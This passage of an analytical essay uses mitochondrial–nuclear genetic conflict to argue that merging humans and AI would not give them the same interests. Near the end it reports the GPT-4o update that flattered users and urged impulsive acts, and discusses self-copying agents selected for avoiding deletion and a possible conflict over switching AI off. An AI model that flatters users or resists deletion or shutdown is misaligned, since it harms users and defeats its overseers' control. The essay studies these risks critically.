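The loss of mitochondria has gone furthest in the oxymonads, single-celled organisms that live in animal guts. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (2023) reports that all three species examined have lost their mitochondria completely, and dates the loss to about 100 million years ago. They can't have mitonuclear conflict because they have no mitochondrial genome.

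Lineages without a mitochondrial genome are free of this conflict by definition, so they are hardly a test of whether integration ends it. The more useful evidence is that all of them have also lost normal respiration. Havird and colleagues note that they live as parasites on the energy of other eukaryotes. No known lineage has moved all its mitochondrial genes into the nucleus and kept normal respiration. Biologists still disagree about whether the remaining genes stay in the mitochondrion because that is useful or because they can't easily move.

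Biologists can also easily mistake missing data for missing mtDNA. They had tentatively suggested that *Amoebophrya*, a parasite of marine plankton, has none. In *The nuclear and mitochondrial genomes of amoebophrya sp. ex Karlodinium veneficum*, DeMontigny and Bachvaroff (2025) found three typical mitochondrial genes in one species, scattered over 491 separate stretches of DNA sequence.

### Conifers that pass mtDNA through pollen

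In the pine family, mtDNA passes through the seed parent, as in most flowering plants. In yews and at least some members of the cypress family, it passes through pollen. Inheritance through pollen reverses the earlier arithmetic for female plants. A mitochondrial gene that stopped a tree from making seeds would spread if the tree made more pollen as a result, and selection on nuclear genes would then favour restoring seed production.

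De Jong and Shmida (2024), in *Paternal Inheritance of Mitochondrial DNA May Lead to Dioecy in Conifers*, modelled how conifers might then evolve dioecy, with male and female organs on separate plants. In the model, a mitochondrial gene first turns some trees into males. The remaining trees make both pollen and seeds, but must compete with the males to fertilise other trees. Selection therefore favours nuclear genes that shift these trees towards making seeds. As they make less pollen, the males face less competition and become more common, which strengthens the shift.

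Eventually the two-sex trees export no pollen and can pass on their mtDNA only by fertilising their own seeds. In one example, a fifth of their seeds are self-fertilised, and these are a fifth as likely to survive as other seeds. Only 1/25 of their investment in seeds then helps transmit their mtDNA. If a nuclear gene arises that turns males into females, it takes over within a few generations. The population ends up half male and half female, with nuclear genes determining sex.

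The broad pattern fits. About 48% of conifer species have separate sexes, compared with about 6% of flowering plants. Botanists list every species in the pine family as having both sexes on the same tree. Separate sexes are the rule among yews and common among junipers, a genus in the cypress family.

However, these labels are unreliable. *Pinus johannis* is listed as having both sexes on each tree, but De Jong and Shmida cite a field study in which 40% of the trees were male, 59% female and only 1% both. This pine probably inherits its mtDNA through seeds, so it has nearly separate sexes without the supposed cause.

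Sex ratios are also inconclusive. As the hypothesis predicts, females outnumbered males in the three members of the pine family that have data, and males outnumbered females in Canada yew. But females also tended to outnumber males in junipers, where the hypothesis predicts the opposite. The model can produce populations with males, females and two-sex trees, and all nine field studies found such mixtures. But some of those studies were of the pine family, so the mixtures don't depend on inheritance through pollen.

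The conifer prediction is plausible but essentially untested, because no conifer species yet has reliable data on both its sex ratio and its mtDNA inheritance. The decisive test would be to cross two species or populations in both directions and compare the sexes of the offspring. If mtDNA affected sex, the offspring's sexes would depend on which parent supplied the pollen. Breeders have made such crosses, but they recorded the growth of the young trees and not their reproduction.

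### Mussels with two mitochondrial lines

Male blue mussels have two types of mtDNA. Every embryo receives both types, but future females keep only their mother's (F). Future males keep both, but their sperm carry only the father's (M). The two types in one male can differ by more than 40% in sequence. *Demystifying the functions of the mitochondrial ORFan proteins in bivalves* (2025) reports this system in more than 100 species from six orders of bivalves, the group that includes mussels and clams.

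M mtDNA reaches later generations only through sons, and F mtDNA only through daughters. Selection should therefore favour M variants that produce more sons and F variants that produce more daughters. Sperm should also be less exposed to mother's curse, because selection can remove M variants that make sperm swim badly.

There is some indirect evidence that M mtDNA once influenced sex. *Evolution of sex-dependent mtDNA transmission in freshwater mussels* (2017) proposes that it descends from an abnormal and possibly selfish genome. New genes derived from *atp8*, a mitochondrial gene for part of the ATP-making enzyme, may have changed how this genome was inherited. *Mitochondrion-to-nucleus communication mediated by RNA export* (2024) describes a related idea that the inheritance system evolved in response to selfish elements, perhaps from viruses, that distorted the sex ratio. If either idea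 is right, conflict can change how mtDNA is inherited, as well as result from how it is inherited.

M mtDNA is strongly associated with males, but that doesn't show that it makes them male. *Paternal mtDNA and Maleness Are Co-Inherited but Not Causally Linked* (2009) concludes that it doesn't in one family of mussels. The sex-distorting origin is still a hypothesis, and no one has demonstrated the expected conflict between the two lines.

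### Small leaks in the route

Occasional inheritance of mtDNA through pollen does little to reduce the conflict. By the earlier threshold, a sterility gene spreads when F > 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of seeds that get their mtDNA from pollen. *High-frequency biparental inheritance of plant mitochondria upon chilling stress* (2026) reports paternal transmission of 0.18% under standard conditions, which raises the threshold from 1 to 1.002. Cold and the loss of a nuclear gene that degrades paternal DNA together raised transmission to 7.34%. Even that would raise the threshold only to 1.08, below the F of 1.26 in the thistle *Cirsium palustre*.

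In bladder campion, between 3 and 6% of seeds carry paternal mtDNA, according to figures in *Can paternal leakage maintain sexually antagonistic polymorphism in the cytoplasm?* (2015), yet the species has several sterility genes and many females. This is rough evidence that conflict can persist even when the two genomes aren't inherited by completely separate routes.

### What a compact genome can change

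Unlike plant mtDNA, animal mtDNA is compact and seldom rearranges. If the supply of suitable mutations matters, animals should have fewer mitochondrial sterility genes than plants, even though their mtDNA is also maternally inherited.

Vellnow and colleagues looked for smaller effects of this kind in a flatworm, *Macrostomum lignano*. They crossed 15 pairs of highly inbred lines. Each worm is both male and female, so both partners in a cross can produce eggs. Each cross therefore produced offspring with nearly identical nuclear genes but mtDNA from one line or the other. Nuclear genes affected every trait measured, while the cytoplasm detectably affected only ovary size, explaining 4.1% of its variation.

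The experiment had enough statistical power to detect substantial effects, and missing testes would be easy to see in a transparent worm. But the founding worms all came from sites within about 10 kilometres of each other, so they may have lacked sterility genes that exist elsewhere. The study also predates the discovery of sterility-causing mtDNA in the snail *Physa acuta*, which shows that such genes are possible in animals. Both sterility-causing types in the snail are very different from normal mtDNA, so perhaps rapid mutation can supply the variants that rearrangement supplies in plants.

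Edmands recalls that biologists once expected male-harming mutations not to persist in the streamlined mitochondrial genomes of animals. Some do persist, but the evidence still fits the weaker prediction that they are rarer in animals than in plants. They may be undercounted, though, because sterile animals are easy to overlook.

Chloroplasts, where plants carry out photosynthesis, can be compared with mitochondria in the same plant. They have their own DNA, replicate separately from the nucleus and are usually inherited from the mother, so they should gain about as little from pollen as mitochondria do. But their DNA rearranges less than mitochondrial DNA, and Havird and colleagues note that biologists have rarely described chloroplast genes that harm male function. Male tissues also hardly need photosynthesis, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rearrangement.

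Bacteria that pass from mother to offspring have more genes than mitochondria and can affect their hosts' reproduction in many more ways. *Wolbachia*, which lives in the cells of many insects and other arthropods, can kill males, turn them into females, make females reproduce without males or stop infected males from fathering young with uninfected females. Mitochondria clearly do only one of these things, harming or sterilising males. Losing genes to the nucleus probably reduced the ways mitochondria can conflict with it, even though the two genomes are still inherited differently.

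### Conflict within the nuclear genome

The nuclear genome doesn't have a single interest either. In mammals, males have one X and one Y chromosome, while in birds, females have one Z and one W. The W therefore passes from mother to daughter with the mtDNA, while the Y passes from father to son without it. An X spends two thirds of its time in females, and a Z spends two thirds in males.

The earlier variant, which gives female carriers 1% more offspring and male carriers half as many, illustrates this. Suppose it is rare and one copy is enough for the full effect.

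| Location of the variant | Growth per generation |
|---|---|
| mtDNA | × 1.01 |
| W chromosome | × 1.01 |
| X chromosome | × 0.81 |
| Ordinary chromosome | × 0.76 |
| Z chromosome | × 0.64 |
| Y chromosome | × 0.50 |

The W chromosome never occurs in males, so a variant on it that helps females but would harm males brings only the benefit. The W replicates with the rest of the nuclear genome, yet selection on it resembles selection on mtDNA. Selection can therefore favor opposing effects in genes that replicate together, as long as they are inherited by different routes. The separate mitochondrial genome matters mainly because it allows a separate route of inheritance.

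Sex chromosomes can also change through turnover, in which a new gene, often on a different chromosome, takes over sex determination. In East African cichlid fish, more than a dozen separate systems have arisen in groups less than two million years old. In the frog genus *Xenopus*, turnovers happen only about once in 46 million years.

In *Resetting the rules*, Rachel Moran proposes that turnover of sex-determining regions can relieve mitonuclear conflict. A new sex-determining region often stops exchanging DNA with its partner chromosome. Nuclear genes for mitochondrial proteins may become trapped there, making useful changes in those genes harder to combine and pass on to both sexes. A later turnover can free the genes by restoring recombination. If so, the conflict should intensify after some turnovers and ease after others.

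Mammals have unusually few genes for mitochondrial proteins on the X chromosome, which may mean that selection favoured moving them off it. In several zones where two kinds of birds interbreed, mtDNA and genes on the Z chromosome switch from one kind's version to the other's at the same place, as expected if genes are trapped. But Moran acknowledges that a selfish W chromosome could produce a similar pattern by carrying the mtDNA with it as it spreads. No one has yet measured how reliably the proposed genetic signs identify trapped genes.

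Much of this evidence also comes from unhealthy hybrids, but mismatched genes can make hybrids unhealthy even when selection doesn't favor different outcomes for the two genomes. The evidence supports Moran's proposal better as an explanation of how inheritance affects mitonuclear mismatch than of how conflict ends.

### What the genomes share and what they dispute

These conflicts concern a small part of what an organism does. An organism must survive, get enough energy and reproduce to pass on either genome, so selection on both generally favours traits such as healthy leaves in a radish and working eggs in an animal.

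The conflict is mainly over males: how much a hermaphrodite invests in pollen or sperm, how many sons a mother has, and how well they survive and reproduce. mtDNA still depends on males indirectly, because females can't reproduce without them. But a plant with a mitochondrial gene that stops it making pollen can usually be fertilized by other plants, so its mtDNA loses little.

There is some conflict over energy too, because an mtDNA copy can gain by replicating faster even if respiration suffers. But selection on most of the other mtDNA copies also favours stopping that copy.

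### The parliament of genes

In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh suggested why such disputes usually do limited damage. A selfish gene lowers the transmission of most other genes in the organism, so selection on those genes favours suppressing it. Since they far outnumber it, a suppressor is likely to arise among them. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority can overrule a small "cabal".

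*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models this mathematically. In the model, a distorter is a gene that increases its own transmission by changing some trait of its carrier. The change lowers the carrier's fitness by a fraction *c*, and a suppressor that prevents the change lowers fitness by a fraction *d*. Once the distorter is common, a suppressor can spread if *d* is less than *c*. Selection therefore favours suppressors of the more harmful distorters, and the distorters that escape suppression do little harm.

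Selection on the distorter itself often makes it harmful enough for a suppressor to spread. A stronger version of the distorter spreads if it gains more through transmission than it loses through its carriers' lower fitness. In the model, the distorter loses its advantage and disappears if the suppressor acts only when the distorter is present.

New distorters keep arising, so Scott and West also calculated the average effect over long periods. Let *k* be the size of the distortion, *θ* the share of genes that would benefit from it, and *D* and *S* the rates per gene at which distorters and suppressors arise. For distorters strong enough to favour suppression, the average distortion is about

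*kθD* / ((1 − *θ*)*S*).

Scott and West estimate *θ* at about 4% for a female-biased sex ratio in humans, counting the genes in the cytoplasm and on the X chromosomes. If distorters and suppressors arise at equal rates per gene, the average distortion is then about 4% of *k*. The mutation rate cancels out if it affects distorters and suppressors equally, and so does genome size.

Evidence from fruit flies supports the general idea. Some X chromosomes cause males to produce mostly daughters by killing sperm that carry a Y. Most species with such an X also have suppressors on other chromosomes. *Drosophila simulans* populations with stronger distortion of the sex ratio also tend to have stronger suppression. Suppressors also evolved in experiments with two species.

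*Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) reports widespread suppression of another sperm-killing element in a natural fly population. Scott and West exclude this element from their model because it gains by destroying rival sperm rather than by changing a trait of the fly. The study shows that suppressors can hold back a selfish gene, but it doesn't test Scott and West's calculations.

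### Where the parliament falls short

Scott and West didn't model mitochondria, whose mutation patterns could change the result. Suppose mtDNA contains 0.1% of an organism's genes. If distorters arise as often per mitochondrial gene as suppressors do per nuclear gene, the average distortion is only 0.1% of *k*. If rearrangements made distorters arise 100 times as often, it would be about 10%. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, but the small number of mitochondrial genes protects the rest of the genome less if those genes produce distorters more often.

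Suppression can also be incomplete. In the model, at least one of the two genes usually becomes universal or disappears, so matings within a population should rarely expose the distortion. Plant species with both females and hermaphrodites are exceptions, because sterility genes and restorers often persist together in them. But such species are rare, and Scott and West claim only that distortion is usually small.

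Selfish genes outside mitochondria can also last a long time. *Ancient gene drives* (2019) describes some that have persisted at stable frequencies, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years, although we would expect them to either take over or be suppressed.

Suppression does not always remove the harm. In the selection experiment, most of the hermaphrodite snails with K mtDNA could still father offspring, but K had a disadvantage of about 20%. The selfish gene and its suppressor can both harm an organism whose traits look normal.

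The majority also has no special tendency to protect the organism's welfare. Selection favours suppressors that increase their own transmission, usually by restoring the carrier's reproduction. It wouldn't favour a gene that relieved suffering but left the number of offspring unchanged.

### Does conflict count against individuality?

The origin of mitochondria is a standard example of an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which formerly separate reproducing units become parts of a new one. One could interpret the remaining conflict as a sign that the transition is incomplete.

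The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann reject such a strict standard. In *Beyond Society* (2009), they define an organism by a high degree of cooperation and very little conflict among its parts. They assess the two separately, because parts that hardly interact may have little conflict without forming an organism. A radish with *orf138* easily qualifies, because its genomes cooperate in every living cell and conflict over little besides pollen.

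This definition makes individuality a matter of degree and sets no exact limit on how much conflict an individual can contain. A worm in which most of the mtDNA carries a harmful deletion is harder to call an individual than a radish without pollen, because the conflict damages respiration throughout the worm's body. Even so, the worm's cells work together to keep it alive and produce eggs.

Scott and West use a different standard. They identify the individual's interest with that of the majority of its genes, so an organism is no less an individual when a minority of its genes have other interests. Their definition therefore allows for conflict within the organism.

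The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes organisms from what he calls Darwinian individuals, two concepts that these definitions tend to combine. An organism is a living system whose parts work together to keep it going, while a Darwinian individual reproduces as a unit that selection can act on. In his example, the bobtail squid and the glowing bacteria in its light organ function together, but the partnership does not reproduce as a unit because each young squid collects its bacteria from the sea.

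Mitochondria are much more closely tied to their hosts than these bacteria are. When a cell divides, both daughter cells get nuclear DNA and mitochondria. But in sexual reproduction, a father passes on half his nuclear genes and normally none of his mtDNA. The particular pair of genomes in an animal is therefore not a reproducing unit by Godfrey-Smith's second standard, however well the two work together during the animal's life.

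Separation alone doesn't explain the conflict, because sexual reproduction also separates nuclear genes from each other. Two genes on different ordinary chromosomes often go to different offspring, but each is as likely to be passed on through a son as through a daughter. Neither can therefore spread by increasing the number of daughters at the expense of sons, as a mitochondrial gene can.

A radish made male-sterile by *orf138* is one organism by Queller and Strassmann's standard, but selection on its mitochondrial and nuclear genomes still favors opposite effects on pollen production. The parts of a single organism can therefore have different evolutionary interests.

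## The argument that merging would give humans and AI the same interests

Several biologists and technologists think that humans and AI systems could become so dependent on each other that they form a single unit. Some of them cite the origin of mitochondria as a precedent. But mitochondria are a counterexample to the idea that merging into a single unit gives the merged parties the same interests.

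### What advocates of merging claim

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has worked out this idea in the most detail. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he imagines a law that requires every person to have an AI device and every parent to copy its contents to a new device for each child. People and their devices would then reproduce together, and natural selection could act on the pair. Rainey compares this to the early evolution of the eukaryotic cell and expects that selection "will drive alignment of replicative fates".

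Rainey and Hochberg, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), argue that growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into one "integrated evolutionary individual". Their main precedent is again the eukaryotic cell. In their scenario, humans might provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the information centre, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that they find it hard to predict how adaptive such a transition would be.

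Rainey (2026) warns in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that selection on the combined unit would favour whichever part coordinated it best, which might not be the human one. Humans could end up like mitochondria, in "an essential but subordinate role". The paper sets out how biologists could recognise such a transition but does not predict one, as the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) points out.

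Other writers reverse the roles. In the Node's *The Next Great Symbiosis* (2025), the geneticist Gene Levinson compares AI to the mitochondrion, as a source of power for human thought. Levinson calls the original merger a "negotiated partnership" and wants AI partnerships to benefit both sides, because a symbiosis that destroys one partner is parasitism. But a partner can do harm without destroying the other, as mitochondria carrying *orf138* do in radishes.

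People in Silicon Valley call the joining of human and machine intelligence "the merge". It could involve electrodes in the brain or simply a close friendship with a chatbot. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it "probably our best-case scenario" in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want something that only one can have, so everyone should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

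Altman comes closest to saying that merging would end conflict, but he presents mutual care as a hope and doesn't explain how merging would produce it. OpenAI now makes more modest claims. Its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which announced funding for a brain-computer interface company, emphasises more direct ways for people "to express intent".

Elon Musk wrote in 2017 that the purpose of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, was to "avoid AI becoming other" (Shen 2017, *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He's Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack*). In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said the problem was speed. Averaged over a day, a person communicates less than one bit per second. Musk said that conversing with a person would be "like talking to a tree" for an AI system that communicates at terabits per second. muskwiki's *Human–AI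 symbiosis* quotes him as saying that faster human output could "better align collective human will with AI".

Interests can be better aligned without being fully shared. A faster connection could help an AI system learn what a person wants, but it would not remove any advantage the system had in doing something else. Similarly, mitonuclear incompatibility, in which the two genomes work poorly together, differs from mitonuclear conflict, in which a variant benefits one genome at the other's expense.

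The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas also regards a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence as a major evolutionary transition. In *What Is Intelligence?*, a conversation with Bratton, he rejects the idea that AI will replace humans. He calls it "dominance-hierarchy thinking", since bacteria persisted and found new habitats after eukaryotes appeared. He also acknowledges that some symbioses are aggressive. He argues that humans would probably survive the transition, but they could do so without having the same interests as AI.

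None of these writers claims that merged humans and AI would have fully shared interests. That strong claim is mostly an inference from the word "merge", which suggests that two parties become one, with nobody left to disagree. The claim is still worth testing because hopes for better alignment often depend on a weaker form of the same reasoning.

### From dependence to shared interests

The argument can be set out in three steps:

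1. Deep integration would make humans and AI systems depend on each other.
2. Parties that depend on each other have the same interests.
3. Deeply integrated humans and AI systems would therefore have the same interests.

The first step is plausible, though dependence can be one-sided. In Rainey's 2023 scheme, the devices depend on people from the start, but people would become fully dependent on the devices only later. Dependence also doesn't prove deep integration. Shi notes in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026), a reply to Rainey and Hochberg, that people may find a navigation system indispensable even though it remains an external aid. At the highest of Shi's five levels of integration, a person and an AI system would jointly maintain and revise memories of events, which no one has yet shown to happen.

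The second step is false even if the first is true. A radish would die without either its mitochondrial or its nuclear genome, so the two depend on each other about as completely as possible. But if the female advantage F is between 1 and 2 and the plants don't pollinate themselves, the two genomes have opposite interests in whether a plant makes pollen.

When two parties depend on each other, neither can gain by destroying the other, but either may still gain from a change that harms the other without destroying it.

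The same is true of interests in the everyday sense of what people want or what is good for them. Suppose a factory buys a part from its only possible supplier, which has no other customers. Each would go bankrupt without the other, but they still have opposite interests in the price of the part. The second step therefore fails both for reproduction, which Rainey writes about, and for what humans and AI want, which Altman writes about.

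If "merged" means having the same goals, then merged humans and AI have the same goals by definition. Shi's highest level is similarly strict, requiring the shared memories to be integrated with human goals. But under such a definition, the argument gives no reason to expect a brain implant, or years of shared records, to produce a merger.

### Why a shared reproductive fate is not enough

A more promising way to repair the argument is to replace dependence with a shared reproductive fate, which Rainey's 2026 paper uses to define transitions in individuality. The second step would then be that parties have the same interests if they can reproduce only together. An AI system that could be copied only when its human partner had a child might seem to meet this condition.

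Mitochondria are a counterexample to this version too. Normally, their DNA reaches the next generation only if its carrier reproduces, but fathers don't pass it on.

Suppose a mother has *d* daughters and *s* sons, and that daughters and sons have equally many children on average. The long-term transmission of her nuclear genes is proportional to *d* + *s*, but that of her mtDNA is proportional to *d* alone. A mitochondrial mutation that gave her one more daughter and two fewer sons would increase the transmission of her mtDNA and reduce that of her nuclear genes.

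The argument would work if both parties were inherited through the same offspring and in the same proportions. One party's transmission would then be a fixed multiple of the other's, so any change that increased one would increase the other. For this to be true of mtDNA, sons would have to pass it on as much as daughters do.

This condition is much stricter than dependence. It has to hold for every change that either party could make, and a single exception, such as sons in the mitochondrial case, is enough to create a conflict. Even if it holds, there can still be competition within one of the parties. If a person's device contained several versions of an AI system, one version might spread by displacing the others, much as selfish mtDNA does in yeast.

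Rainey would answer that selection on the partnership gradually aligns the partners' interests. The 2023 paper supports this with an experiment on two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which differed only in whether they glowed green or red. The researchers grew 60 mixed communities in separate wells. Every 48 hours, they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mixture and started two new communities from each, using about 100 cells per new community. After 35 rounds, the communities still contained both strains. When the researchers instead chose the 30 communities at random, the green strain took over completely because it grew faster.

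Selection among communities can therefore hold back a partner that has an advantage within each community. But the experiment doesn't show that the green strain lost its advantage, and the researchers maintained the balance by discarding uneven communities. In a mathematical model that Rainey cites, the cells evolve interactions that keep the mixture stable without such intervention, which would be much closer to real alignment. However, both strains in the experiment travelled to the new wells in the same samples, so neither was in a position like that of mtDNA in sons, who don't pass it on.

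### Three possible routes for AI

Rainey's 2026 paper describes three ways humans and AI might move towards becoming a single evolutionary individual. They differ in how the AI systems persist or reproduce, and so in how closely the transmission of those systems would match that of human genes.

In the first, AI systems influence human evolution without reproducing. Developers retrain and update them, and the improvements carry over, as already happens with large language models. The closest equivalent to transmission for such a system is continued operation, which depends on how many people use it and who pays for it. A change that attracted more users could help the system persist even if it led those users to have fewer children.

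Rainey also considers a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with particular AI systems, making human reproduction completely dependent on AI. But a system with a billion users would hardly be affected if some of them had no children, so its persistence would still not depend on any one person passing on their genes.

In the second route, AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages that form partnerships with humans. Rainey expects that such lineages might develop "divergent interests", and that maintaining cooperation would require policing, sanctions or a choice of partners. Human and AI inheritance would coincide only if an AI system could copy itself solely when its human partner had a child. If it could also spread to unrelated people, it might benefit from doing so while harming its partner.

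Businesses could be another example of this problem. Rainey imagines companies that encode their routines, knowledge and training methods in AI systems. Copies of these systems could then start new companies and recruit staff. Market competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most successful copies, and companies would probably keep people who followed the AI system's decisions. The staff and the system might depend on each other every day, but the staff's children would have no part in the company's reproduction.

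The third route, in which AI passes from parents to children, is the most favourable to the argument. It requires no change to human DNA, only a reliable rule for giving each child a system derived from those of the parents. The exact rule matters a great deal, though. Citing mitochondria, Rainey suggests in the 2023 paper that copying from one parent would probably work best, and asks whether the choice of parent should be tied to gender.

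If AI systems were passed on only by mothers, sons would be a dead end for them, as they are for mtDNA. Suppose a rare variant of an AI system gives relationship advice that leads women to have 1% more children than average and men half as many, the same figures used earlier for a mitochondrial mutation.

| How each child gets an AI system | Growth of the variant per generation |
|---|---|
| Copied from the mother | × 1.01 |
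| Copied from the father | × 0.50 |
| Copied from one parent chosen at random | × 0.76 |
| For comparison, an ordinary human gene with the same effects | × 0.76 |

Under the maternal rule, the variant spreads even though it halves the number of children men have. The paternal rule prevents this but would let a variant spread if it helped men and harmed women. Choosing the parent at random avoids both problems, because each child is as likely to get the father's system as the mother's. The variant then spreads only if a human gene with the same effects would also spread.

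Random copying from one parent therefore comes close to satisfying the stricter condition, but it would be hard to enforce. If parents could choose which system to pass on, a variant could spread by being chosen more often. A variant that caused its users to have 10% fewer children would maintain its numbers if about 56% of those children received it, instead of half (2 × 0.9 × 0.556 ≈ 1). It would also do so under random copying if one in ten users passed an extra copy to someone outside the family. In both cases, a human gene with the same effect on the number of children would decline.

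AI companies could also update many families' systems at once, and a variant's success would then depend partly on what the companies chose to distribute. Rainey doubts that the information passed between generations could ever be free of outside influence, and warns that political, cultural or religious groups might use it to further their own interests.

### Are mostly shared interests enough?

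A defender of merging could reply that the partners don't need identical interests. Eukaryotes have been very successful even though their two genomes conflict over a few traits. A partnership between humans and AI might likewise survive occasional conflicts and benefit both.

This is a reasonable position, and closer to what most advocates of merging claim. But people who hold it can no longer conclude that integration would produce the same interests, and they have to accept that dependence alone doesn't keep conflict small. In eukaryotes, restorer genes, inheritance from one parent and the destruction of faulty mitochondria help limit the harm. Anyone who relies on this precedent needs to explain what would limit the harm from conflict between humans and AI.

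The number of traits in which the partners share an interest is also a poor measure of how serious their conflicts are. Producing pollen is only one of a radish's many traits, but pollen carries half of the nuclear genes that the next generation inherits. Similarly, humans and AI systems might share interests in most everyday tasks but have opposite interests in whether people can switch the systems off.

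The success of eukaryotes partly reflects which lineages survived. A population that died out because a sterility gene took over has no descendants today, so looking only at living species makes the partnership seem safer than it was. Even in successful species, individuals can fare badly. The families in Quebec persisted for centuries, while many of the sons who inherited the mitochondrial mutation died in infancy.

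Better alignment would not necessarily protect what people value, either. In the Max Planck Institute's account, Hochberg says that a transition involving humans and AI need not be threatening, because earlier transitions often reduced autonomy but led to "more complex and stable forms of organisation". But that stability belongs to the combined organism. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and can no longer live on its own. Humans in a similar position could lose much of their freedom even if the partnership flourished.

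## Where the comparison between mitochondria and AI systems holds and fails

Mitochondrial and nuclear genes conflict over males because fathers normally pass on their nuclear genes but not their mitochondrial ones. AI systems have no parents, so the comparison is useful only if something else determines which of them persist and spread. In practice, companies keep some models and retire others, users choose among products, and developers build new systems from old ones.

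*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems can meet the conditions for natural selection. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must propagate more than others. The second condition doesn't require reproduction. A new model can resemble an older one because developers modified the old one or reused its architecture, data or training environment.

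A transmission route for AI is therefore whatever determines which models, settings or agents keep running, get copied or become the basis for new ones. Like a route of inheritance, it gives some effects more weight than others. For example, selection on mtDNA normally gives no weight to effects on males.

For an AI system, the effects relevant to selection might include users' approval, the company's revenue and users' health. If selection gives health little weight, a change that harms users' health can spread, though how likely this is depends on the arrangement.

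| Arrangement | What passes on | Who or what selects | When selection tracks the user's good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrally updated assistant | The model and the methods for training it | The company, guided by tests, ratings and revenue | When those measures register harm as well as satisfaction |
| Personal AI passed on within a family | Memories, settings and perhaps the model | The family's rule, and any company that hosts the system | When the family controls the copying and can recognise harm |
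| Self-copying agents | Code, instructions or model parameters | Access to computing power and success in avoiding deletion | Only while copying depends on serving users |

### A centrally updated assistant

A new mitochondrial mutation starts in a single cell, whereas a change to a centrally updated assistant can reach almost every user within days. When ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, they all started with the same default personality, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default could not suit everyone.

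In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a stage of training in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

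The decision to release the model was a second stage of selection, and it also favoured the sycophantic version. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

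Selection can change direction even when a trait's effects stay the same. Suppose a company gives each version a score of *w* × approval + (1 − *w*) × quality, where independent experts judge quality. To use invented numbers, if a flattering version gains 2 points in approval and loses 3 in quality, its score rises when 2*w* is greater than 3(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 0.6. A company that raised *w* from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore go from rejecting this version to releasing it.

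The GPT-4o update shows that selection for users' immediate approval can diverge from selection for what is good for them. It doesn't show that the model had an interest in flattering anyone. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so the case can't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed by itself.

### A personal AI passed on within a family

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* mentions parents who already hand down devices or set up a child's digital environment with their own data and subscriptions. A personal AI could likewise pass on its settings and its memories of the parents.

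If each child's AI system were copied from one parent at random, selection on the systems would be close to selection on human genes. It would favour systems that led people to have more children, whether or not those children lived well. Parents who chose which system to pass on could consider the child's good, but they might also favour a system that was only good at pleasing parents.

Either rule works only if the family controls the copies. If the memories are on a company's servers, access to them also depends on what happens to the company. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the winning bidder for its brand, apps and AI models, at a price of over $32 million. The company says that user data will move with the platform so that people can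 keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, and says that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. A court must still approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 attorneys general had already moved to block the sale. They say the company holds chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia had set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract the company filed on November 5 included none of them, though the court could still add protections when it approves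 a sale.

Many users may want this continuity, so the sale could be good for them. But an auction selected the new owner, and users' welfare could affect the outcome only through the terms of the sale, the states' objections and the court. The pressures that decide who runs a chatbot can therefore favor something other than what is good for its users. This doesn't show that the buyer will harm anyone, or that the characters have an interest in surviving. A family's AI system could be sold in the same way unless the family had its own copy.

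### Agents that copy themselves

Selection among agents that copy themselves does not require anyone to choose between them. An agent that obtains more computing power or avoids deletion leaves more copies, whether or not it is useful to anyone.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry discusses Tierra, a closed digital environment in which small programs replicate and compete for memory and processing time. He recounts that such systems have produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests that version on programming tasks. People chose the tests, and the results largely determine which agents produce further versions. An agent can therefore rewrite its own code while people still control what selection favours.

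Boudry thinks some agents will probably reproduce without human supervision at some point, either by accident or because someone releases them deliberately. Attempts to delete them would favour those that are hardest to delete, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects the result to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and security software, which neither side has won permanently. Even then, whether an agent gets copied would depend less on whether it benefits anyone than under the other arrangements.

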